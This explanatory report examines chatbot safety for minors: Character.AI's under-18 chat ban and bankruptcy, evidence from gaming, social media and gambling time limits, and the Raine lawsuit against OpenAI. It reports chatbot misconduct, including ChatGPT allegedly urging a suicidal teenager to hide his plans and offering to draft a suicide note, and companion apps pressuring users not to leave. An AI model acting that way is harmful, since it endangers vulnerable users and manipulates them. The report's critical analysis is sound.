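Teenagers could still read their old chats, create characters, and make videos, stories and streams with them. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, admitted to The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on these features than on chat, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The features are also a poor substitute for a confidant, since a girl who used to talk to a character every night could put it in a video but could no longer chat with it about her day.

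### How the company decides who is a minor

Anand said fewer than 10% of users gave an age under 18, which would be fewer than two million of the platform's roughly 20 million monthly users. He acknowledged that the company couldn't know the real number until it began using its new age detection model.

That model estimates age from a user's conversations, activity and linked social media accounts, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. In the interim period, the company also judged age by the type of character a user chose (EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*). Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, for example by showing government ID.

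These appeals correct only the mistake of classifying an adult as a minor. A 25-year-old who enjoys high-school dramas and gets locked out can complain and show a driving licence, but a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has every reason to keep quiet. Complaints will therefore make it look as if the system mainly misclassifies adults, even if it misses far more children. The campaign group ParentsTogether welcomed the ban as recognition of serious risks but objected that the company hadn't made clear how it would enforce the ban.

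### What happened to the teenagers?

The most direct evidence comes from *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which studied Reddit posts about losing or leaving AI companions in five forums, of which r/CharacterAI was by far the largest. The paper calls the ban on minors "much-needed", but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Across the forums, people who treated their companion most like a person tended to express the most intense grief. Those who thought the loss could be undone often got stuck repeatedly trying to bring the companion back.

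This shows that the ban badly upset some people, but not how many. The researchers collected the posts on 7 January 2026, six weeks after the deadline, and closely analysed about 800 of them, which covered every kind of ending. The common patterns they describe involve model updates, new safety filters, technical errors and users' own decisions to leave. None is specific to losing access because of age.

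The study also can't separate teenagers from adults, since Reddit doesn't display users' ages. Some of the angriest complaints about the ban could have come from adults whom the age model had mistaken for minors. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 disruptions to companion services and found more anxiety and suicidal expression across events, but it too measured whole forums rather than individual users.

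These data probably miss many affected teenagers. Most people who use an app never post about it, and a teenager hiding a chatbot boyfriend from her parents may be especially unlikely to. Teenagers who felt relieved or took up another hobby also have little reason to post. Of the 651,492 posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues retrieved from r/CharacterAI, about 60% were unusable because they had been deleted or removed, or contained no text. If moderators removed the most distressed messages, or teenagers later regretted and deleted them, the study would understate the distress.

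Neither study counts how many barred teenagers moved to another app or got past the age checks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote users who moved a companion to a new service by exporting old chats or writing a summary of its personality, and one who said a partner that began on GPT was "now running in Kindroid". Teenagers who could still read their old Character.AI chats had the material to do the same. To get past the age checks, an American teenager could try a parent's identity card on Persona, much as some young users in China planned to do.

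Character.AI could have used its own records to count how many flagged accounts passed an adult check, how many came back only to reread old chats, and how many never returned. To learn how the teenagers were doing, it would have had to ask them, ideally before the limit began and again a few months after the ban.

### Was it right to remove chat?

The case for removal is that the company couldn't make the product safe for minors quickly enough. Users create the characters, so moderators have to find and remove the dangerous ones while people keep making more. Better moderation also wouldn't address the worry that relationships with chatbots could harm teenagers even when the chats contain nothing objectionable. Finding out how these relationships affect teenagers could take years, and without removal they would have kept using the product in the meantime.

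Removal also has a downside, which falls mostly on the teenagers most attached to the chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans that cut children off from beneficial tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She is writing about legislation, and her argument is weaker against one company closing one feature, because teenagers can still use other chatbots. But if a teenager replaces Character.AI with a service that has no filters or helpline link, Character.AI's ban has made that teenager less safe.

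How much support under-18s lost is uncertain. Common Sense Media says the platform may help with loneliness but that the claim rests on "shaky ground". The Replika trial found no significant effect on loneliness, but its participants were given a chatbot they hadn't sought out. The result may not apply to teenagers who lost access to one they may have organised their evenings around.

Character.AI could have immediately stopped minors from opening new accounts, since new users had no companion to lose, while giving existing users a longer wind-down and help from a person. But the teenagers most likely to suffer from an abrupt ending may also be the ones most at risk if they continue. Setzer, for example, had talked to his chatbots for months. A longer wind-down would therefore have needed close supervision, and parents had little reason to trust the company with that, given its record with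 suicide-themed characters.

Lawyers for the families praised the ban but doubted that it would solve the problem. One of them, Meetali Jain, expects the next wave of lawsuits to focus on harm to adults, according to Watwe's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The age limit does not protect lonely users once they turn 18, when they can have the same conversations.

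### Did the shrinking limit work as a wind-down?

The announcement gave teenagers nearly four weeks' notice, which was probably useful. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction, rather than stopping suddenly, reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached. The experiment supports giving notice, but it doesn't show that gradually cutting the daily allowance helps further.

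The first stage, a two-hour daily cap, may have changed little for most teenagers if the average user does spend about two hours a day on the platform. It would have affected the heaviest users immediately. The company announced the starting limit and the final date but described the steps between them only as a "ramp down", which would have made it hard for teenagers to plan.

A falling time limit can also look more effective than it is. If the limit cut a boy's use of Character.AI from three hours a day to two and then one, and he spent the lost time on another company's chatbot, Character.AI's records would show a steady decline even though he still spent three hours a day with chatbots. A teenager whom the age model identified only after 25 November would have had no gradual reduction.

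Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that people cope better with an ending when it offers closure, and they criticise companion platforms for giving users no farewell. Character.AI left the ending rather ambiguous, because the characters were still there, old conversations were still readable, and a 17-year-old could expect to get chat back within a year. That may have comforted some teenagers, but it could also have encouraged the hope of getting a companion back, which kept some Reddit users stuck.

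The four weeks also gave the company time, since it was still building its experience for under-18s and introducing age checks when it announced the change. The reduction therefore seems to have worked as advance notice, but there is no good evidence that it weaned anyone off open-ended chat. The company could have tested this by keeping a random half of the teenagers at two hours a day until the deadline, reducing the limit for the rest, and comparing how both groups felt afterwards.

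### Bankruptcy and a new owner

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer.

The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s doesn't explain Character.AI's bankruptcy, though it may have cost the company money. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month, which it called an improvement. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable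 even without them. The reported figures don't separate teenagers' spending from adults', so they can't show how much revenue the ban cost.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which plans to keep the platform running, had won the auction. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

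Two days after the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). A draft sale contract published in November left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

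Adults will keep their characters and chat histories under the new owner, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer. This prevents the buyer from getting children's intimate conversations. About a year after losing the ability to add to their old chats, teenagers could also lose the chats themselves, which the company let them keep in 2025. The company didn't say in its announcement what will happen to under-18s' accounts.

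The new owner could also reverse the ban. Character.AI adopted it voluntarily, and Adam's Law allows minors to use companion chatbots within limits. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but didn't mention keeping under-18s out of open-ended chat in its announcement. The court could make the ban a condition of the sale, and the undisclosed settlements might already require it.

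## Time limits in games, social media and gambling

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a time limit on chatbots. California's limits don't begin until July 2027, and China's chatbot rules are less than five months old. The closest evidence comes from video games, social media and gambling, where governments and companies have tried measures ranging from polite prompts to national bans.

### South Korea's night-time ban

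From 20 November 2011, South Korea banned companies from providing online games to children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban, nicknamed the "Cinderella law", aimed to prevent addiction and protect children's sleep, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2015) explain in *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection*. Companies had to check players' real names and ages, and anyone who broke the ban risked up to two years in prison or a fine of 10 million won. Parents could not waive the ban, so critics argued that it infringed parents' right to bring up their children, as well as children's freedom to play.

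The best evaluation found very little effect. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey to compare about 142,000 teenagers aged 15 or under with about 102,000 older ones between 2011 and 2015. The ban reduced the younger group's internet use by an estimated 3.6 minutes a day in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 there was no statistically significant difference. The ban did not change sleeping hours or internet addiction. A Korean paper, *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown* (2014), looked at gaming itself and found no effect.

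An average reduction of 3.6 minutes could hide a useful change for a few children. Kim and colleagues cite a survey from around the time the ban began, in which only 10.2% of 9- to 14-year-olds played games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If a tenth of the younger group each gave up 36 minutes and everyone else carried on as before, the average would fall by 3.6 minutes. Averaging could also hide some extra sleep for these children. But even if a few children did benefit this much, the benefit had faded within about three years.

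When the government decided to repeal the ban in 2021, it said children had moved to phone games, which the ban didn't cover, and mostly used the internet for videos and social media, according to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (2021). Ministers also accepted that the ban could infringe children's right to make their own decisions.

A dispute over Minecraft, a building game popular with children, helped end the ban on 1 January 2022. Han (2021) reports in *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022* that teenagers protested after Microsoft, which runs the game, announced that it would apply the ban to users under 16 as it merged its account systems.

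South Korea kept a milder system that lets parents of under-18s block games at times they choose. Larger game companies must offer it, but it applies only if a family asks for it, whereas California's limits will apply unless a parent relaxes them. The 2014 paper found that the parental system had no effect on playing time either.

### Did China's limits reduce gaming?

China restricted minors' gaming much more severely. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play for no more than 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players must register with an official ID, and games log minors out when their time is up.

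The largest evaluation found no sign that the 2019 rule worked. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed about seven billion hours of play in the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after. The data covered 2.4 billion player profiles and came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The proportion of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. They also found no fall when they followed 10,000 individual profiles through the change, or when they repeated the main analysis around the 2021 rule.

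But Unity's data did not include players' ages, and the rule applied only to minors. Zendle and colleagues note that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on the games of Tencent, China's largest games company, in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and the rule had stopped them all, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Heavy play in countries such as Belgium and Sweden changed by more than that over the same weeks without any such rule, so the effect could have gone unnoticed even if the rule had worked completely.

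Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data can't really settle the question. The data also can't show what happened across the industry, because most of the games came from small developers. Large companies may have enforced the rule while some of their young players moved to smaller games that didn't enforce it.

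Tencent's figures suggest that the rules sharply reduced gaming by minors. By late 2022, minors accounted for only 0.7% of playing time on its games, according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). Tencent was also using facial recognition to catch children on their parents' accounts. But the company would presumably count any child who got past that check as an adult, so the reported share would also fall if more children evaded it.

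Surveys of children point to a smaller fall. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,715 children, with an average age of about 11, how long they had played before and after the 2021 rule. The average fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 93.6% complied with the rule.

Those two results are hard to reconcile. The limit of three hours a week comes to about 26 minutes a day, so an average of 44 minutes is well over it. Zhou and colleagues say that the total may include offline games, which the rule doesn't restrict. The children may also have misremembered, or been reluctant to admit to breaking the rules.

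Another survey also suggests a small change. *The impact of the world's first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour* (Li, Valerino-Perea and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,054 pupils in the province of Guangxi from autumn 2020 to autumn 2021. Their total screen time fell by about 10 minutes a day, but their use of phones, tablets and handheld consoles, the devices on which Chinese children mainly play online, did not clearly change. The government also restricted homework and private tutoring in 2021, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't isolate the effect of the gaming rule.

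The children who played most were probably the most willing to evade the rule. In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), Zhou and colleagues surveyed 430 children who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 restrictions. When they wanted to play but couldn't, 14% used a relative's identity and 3% rented someone else's account. In *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, Xiao (2025) objects that these were not typical heavy gamers, because anyone playing online for two hours a day had probably already found a way around the 2019 rule, which limited children to 90 minutes on most days.

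### Did playing less help?

A time limit is useful only if people do something better with the time, or if the activity was harming them. The most informative study is Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China*, which compares high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 or 19, before and after the 2021 rule. The older students faced no limit, so the comparison removes the effect of anything else that changed equally for both groups. Wang estimates that the rule cut minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day. But their study time, grades and health did not measurably improve, and their self-reported well-being declined slightly.

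Wang could have missed small benefits, because each survey included fewer than a thousand high-school students and relied on their own estimates of their class rank. Exam scores from 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou hint at a small benefit. In academic schools in areas with good internet access, scores fell slightly once students turned 18 and could play freely. But if an hour a day online had been seriously harming the average student, removing it should have produced a clearer improvement.

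This may be partly because children replaced gaming with other screen time. Of the 430 heavy gamers, 59% said they watched short videos when they couldn't play, while 36% played sports and 38% went out with family or friends. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule increased short-video use. That may be right, but they asked what the children did when a game was unavailable, not whether they watched more videos than before.

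Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, report a more encouraging result. They followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Among the 151 who initially scored as addicted to their smartphones, the average addiction score fell from 41 to 30, below the threshold for addiction. But people selected for an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing has changed. The other adolescents' scores barely moved, and everyone in the study was under the restrictions, so the improvement could be partly or wholly a statistical effect.

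### TikTok's prompt and limits people set themselves

TikTok gave teenagers a default prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. When the company tested it, average use fell by about 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents cited in a lawsuit by Kentucky and reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Average use was still 47 minutes above the point at which the prompt should have appeared.

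TikTok may not have wanted the prompt to do much more. Kentucky alleges that the company's first measure of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that it planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. Louisville Public Media (2024), which found that the state had failed to redact parts of its complaint properly, reported that TikTok publicly called the prompt a limit. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, the test shows how little a prompt can achieve when the company that designed it profits if it fails, and a company more determined to reduce use might do better.

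Limits that people set for themselves have worked better. *Digital Addiction* (2021), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomised trial with 1,933 participants. Some received an app that let them set a daily limit for each of the other apps on their phone, which they usually couldn't override immediately. Access to these limits reduced use of the apps in the study by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%.

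The trial also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which Allcott and colleagues take as evidence that it is habit-forming. Their policy brief for the Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction* (2026), attributes about a third of social media use to addiction. If chatbots create habits in the same way, even a temporary limit might have lasting benefits. But the participants had agreed to try to cut down, so the finding may not apply to teenagers who are locked out of a chatbot without agreeing to it.

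### Forced breaks in gambling

Gambling companies have run the closest experiment to a chatbot session limit. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator, already stopped online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. In spring 2020 it randomly assigned some players to longer breaks. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) analysed 156,989 breaks among 21,129 players, who could not avoid a break by opening another session. The table shows how soon after a break players resumed, in the groups given no extra information about their spending.

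| Length of forced break | After half of breaks, players resumed within | After a quarter of breaks, they stayed away for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

A 90-second break barely interrupted players. After 15 minutes, many had evidently found something else to do, or at least felt less urgency to play. California's session limit sets no minimum wait, so an operator could comply by letting teenagers back in after 90 seconds, though so short a break might have almost no effect.

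Adding a log-out button to the pop-up lengthened the pause by about 24%. Hiding the countdown clock during a 90-second break, so that players didn't know when they could resume, was associated with a further 66% increase. But telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day didn't significantly affect how long they stayed away. Hopfgartner and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which only a very small proportion of gamblers stopped in response to pop-up messages alone.

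The trial measured what players did after each break, not whether they gambled less over the whole month. In all the groups, players typically bet about a fifth less in the hour after a break than in the hour before it. The length of the break made no consistent difference, so the drop probably occurred because an unusually intense session tends to be followed by a calmer one.

Much longer breaks may have a larger effect. A European company began imposing a 60-minute break on British casino players who had made at least ten deposits within 24 hours. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it. The proportion of players who stopped depositing for the rest of the day rose from 27% to 68%, according to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling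 Behaviour*. The study covered only one company, so it can't show how many of those players went to another casino.

Breaks might also make people want to continue. In a laboratory study that Hopfgartner and colleagues describe, 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Those who then had an eight-minute break reported the strongest cravings, followed by those who had three minutes and then those who had no break. No real money was at stake, and few of the students were likely to be committed gamblers. The Norwegian players, who provide better evidence about real gambling, did not return faster or bet more after longer breaks, but nobody asked them about cravings.

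### Which features matter?

Limits seem to work much better when users can't easily dismiss them. TikTok's prompt reduced use by 1.4%, while the self-set limits, which usually imposed a delay, reduced it by about 16%. Those studies involved different people and apps, so the gap is only suggestive. The Norwegian trial is more convincing because it randomly varied the length of the delay, and players stayed away longer when the delay was longer.

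It is less clear how much a limit's effect depends on who sets it. People who choose their own limit have already decided to cut down, so they have less reason to evade it. Self-set limits therefore suit an adult who wants help, but they do nothing for someone who doesn't think they have a problem. A government limit can reach that person, but it also restricts many people who were doing fine and gives the most determined a reason to cheat. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned similar people to either a limit they chose or an identical one imposed on them, which would separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the limit.

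Children can get around either kind of limit by switching devices or accounts. South Korean children could switch to a phone, and Chinese children could use a grandparent's identity. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), an interview study of how children get around age checks on social media, found that they rarely needed anything sophisticated. One 13-year-old girl whose TikTok account was banned made a new one and said she was 16. Another time, she already had a spare account. The children knew about tools that disguise a user's location but didn't bother with them because easier methods worked. The interviews can't show how common this is among children, but they suggest that a limit attached to an account is weak if opening another account is quick.

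The Norwegian break was hard to avoid because every player had a personal account that covered all the operator's games. A chatbot company could likewise enforce a break across all its characters, but it could not stop a user from going to a competitor.

### Why chatbots may be different

A gambler who has to stop for 15 minutes loses some entertainment and may gain time to think. The delay that makes a gambling break effective could be dangerous in a chatbot, because someone who has just told it about an assault, or about wanting to die, may lose the only listener they have at that moment. None of these studies measured what happened to people interrupted while seeking support, so they can't show how often or how badly a limit would hurt them.

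The social side of gaming may also make limits easier to accept. Wang notes that confining Chinese minors to the same hour made it easier for friends to play together, so a child who logged off at nine wasn't missing much. A companion chatbot's appeal doesn't depend on whether classmates are online, so limiting everyone at once wouldn't make it less tempting.

Attachment to a character could make users either less or more likely to switch apps when they reach a time limit. A girl who has spent months with one character may not want to talk to a stranger on another app. She might wait for tomorrow's allowance, or she might copy the character's personality into a new service, as some Reddit users described doing. A boy who wants comfort from anyone could open a general assistant within seconds. The gaming studies offer little guidance here because they concern access to a type of entertainment,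 not separation from a particular companion.

The main difference is that a chatbot can talk with the user about the limit, whereas a slot machine can only display a message. Ten minutes before the end, the chatbot could mention the time, help the user bring a difficult subject to a close and ask whether there is someone they could call. But it can also undermine the limit by saying that it will be lonely, or by raising something intriguing just before the screen locks, much as some companion apps already do when users say goodbye. A trial of session limits would therefore need to examine what the chatbot says in the last few minutes, as well as how long the user stays away.

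## Ending a conversation when a user is in crisis

California's lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Among other things, they want the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family in October 2025, his parents allege that by late 2024 he was telling it about his anxiety, and that from January it gave him detailed information about suicide methods. In March he sent it photographs of injuries from an attempt, and it continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them from his family. Five days before he died, it offered to draft a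 suicide note.

Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems also classified 377 messages as self-harm content. If those figures are right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, and the failure was in the response.

The Raines blame a change in OpenAI's instructions to its models. ChatGPT originally had to refuse outright when someone asked about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing its GPT-4o model, OpenAI told ChatGPT to help such users feel "heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that the company did this to keep people engaged. They add that OpenAI loosened its rules again in February 2025, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits their argument, but he may also have used ChatGPT more because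 he was getting worse.

The Raines' complaint is inconsistent about what should trigger a cutoff. In one passage they ask for it in response to "self-harm content", which would cut off a girl who says she used to hurt herself and wants to know how to tell her mother. In another they ask for it "when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". On a narrow reading, that would stop only conversations about methods of self-harm or suicide, and the girl could keep talking. The Raines also want refusals that users cannot get around, and mandatory reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

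OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company's lawyers said in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. They also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that people ignored his cries for help. The company attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product and relied on its user agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

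OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. But ChatGPT could have given him a hundred referrals and also said what his parents allege. Suggesting that he talk to someone he trusts does little good if the chatbot later advises him to hide his plans from his family.

The case is at an early stage. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT product liability cases in a coordinated proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether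 a company must make its chatbot end a conversation like Adam's.

### Why long conversations are riskier

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

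OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, but did not explain why. One plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If the user and the chatbot have already exchanged hundreds of messages that treat suicide as an ordinary topic, another such message may be the most natural continuation. OpenAI's software for blocking harmful replies also sometimes let them through because it rated them as less serious than they were.

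OpenAI began to change its systems within days. In September 2025 it started moving some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company said these models applied its safety rules more consistently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by October an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also reports "over 95% reliability" in longer conversations.

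OpenAI doesn't specify whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. OpenAI chose these test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so ordinary conversations should go better, but a suicidal teenager's nightly conversations with a chatbot are not ordinary.

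Chatbots can also miss warning signs that are spread over several chats. On Monday someone might mention wanting to die, and on Tuesday ask a question that looks harmless on its own. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the accompanying updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread across chats. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave four in ten responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave one in ten unsafe.

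Even those results are for an older model, which OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT in August 2026 with versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also tested the new versions on mental health conversations. By the company's own measures, ChatGPT is now considerably safer than the version Adam used. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that, in real use, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often than before. But that figure is an average across many users, so it can't show how well the safeguards work for someone who confides in ChatGPT every day for months.

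Other companion chatbots can fail much sooner. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had an AI model play nine users with problems such as depression or an eating disorder, and collected 1,674 exchanges with Replika. Another model classified 15.2% of the replies as harmful. Replika often went along with talk of self-harm instead of steering the user away from it. The researchers limited each high-risk scenario to 15 turns, so a rule that ended only very long conversations would not have prevented these replies. They designed the scenarios to provoke harmful replies, so the rate among all Replika users is probably much lower.

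### What can a chatbot do in a crisis?

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she plans to kill herself that night. The operator has six main options and can combine several.

The chatbot could refuse to discuss the subject. ChatGPT's old rule produced answers such as "I can't answer that", which would withhold information about methods but also leave the user without any support. OpenAI's later approach is to refuse the dangerous part of a request and still respond to the person's distress.

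The chatbot could give the user a crisis helpline number. ChatGPT refers Americans to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and people in Britain to Samaritans. This is quick and cheap, but the user has to make the call.

The operator could move the conversation to a model that handles crises better. The user wouldn't have to explain the situation again and might not notice the switch. But they would still be talking to software, and the second model could also make mistakes.

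**Connection to a person.** A button could connect her directly to a crisis counsellor. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. A counsellor can ask where she is and arrange help, which a chatbot usually can't. But she may give up if the wait is long.

OpenAI alerts parents to signs of acute distress if they have linked their account to their teenager's. For many teenagers this may be the most useful response, because a parent can go into their room within seconds, but it could also be the most dangerous one if the parent is the reason the teenager wants to die.

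**Conversation cutoff.** This stops both harmful replies and helpful ones, and anything that happens next depends on what the operator leaves on the screen.

Adults can set up something similar to a parental notice for themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects a possible serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the situation. If they agree it may be serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up, without details of the chat.

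OpenAI tries to complete these reviews within an hour, which is fast for a human check but may be too slow for someone who intends to act immediately. The feature also can't help people who have nobody to nominate, and they may be the ones who rely most on a chatbot. The police might be the alternative for them, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

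### The crisis protocol in Adam's Law

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators that admit children to have a documented crisis protocol. The text reproduced by GovBuddy requires "timely in-service support" with a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

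- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent helpline

Under the "at least one" wording, an operator can put a call button on the screen without telling a parent. Maria Raine testified for the bill, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, but the final law is much weaker than the court order she and her husband are seeking. It does not require an automatic cutoff or a report to parents whenever a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

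Some of this flexibility is justified. The operator can choose to notify a parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, an exception that China's emergency-contact duty lacks. A girl whose father beats her could therefore get the helpline instead. But the operator may not know about the violence unless she has told the chatbot.

The operator must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that it may notify a parent. This is fairer than surprising them, though some will then hide their suicidal thoughts. An operator could reduce that risk by always offering the helpline and notifying parents only in the most urgent cases.

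A stricter rule applies when an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. A family in the Raines' position would then have a better chance of finding out what the chatbot said.

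The law doesn't specify how accurate an operator's detection must be. An operator must notify a parent or offer a direct connection only when it "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so an operator whose detector misses more threats would have to act less often. The law's independent audits might expose such an operator, but auditors will have no legal standard for how many missed cases are too many.

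### Most alarms would be false

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations each week with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put its weekly users at more than 900 million, so at the same rate about 1.35 million people would show such signs.

They are a much smaller share of users than the 2% in the earlier example of a dependence detector, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. Suppose an operator has a detector with a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people who show signs of planning suicide, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's system. In a million users:

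- 1,500 people show signs of planning, and the detector flags 1,425 of them and misses 75
- 998,500 people do not, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985
- of the 11,410 people flagged, 1,425 are correct, or about one in eight

The errors come mostly from the second group because it is so large. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would find another 75 people but barely change the proportion of correct flags. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and nearly three in five flags would then be right. OpenAI acknowledges the same tradeoff and accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Detection errors also make its 0.15% figure uncertain, since the company had to detect these conversations to count them.

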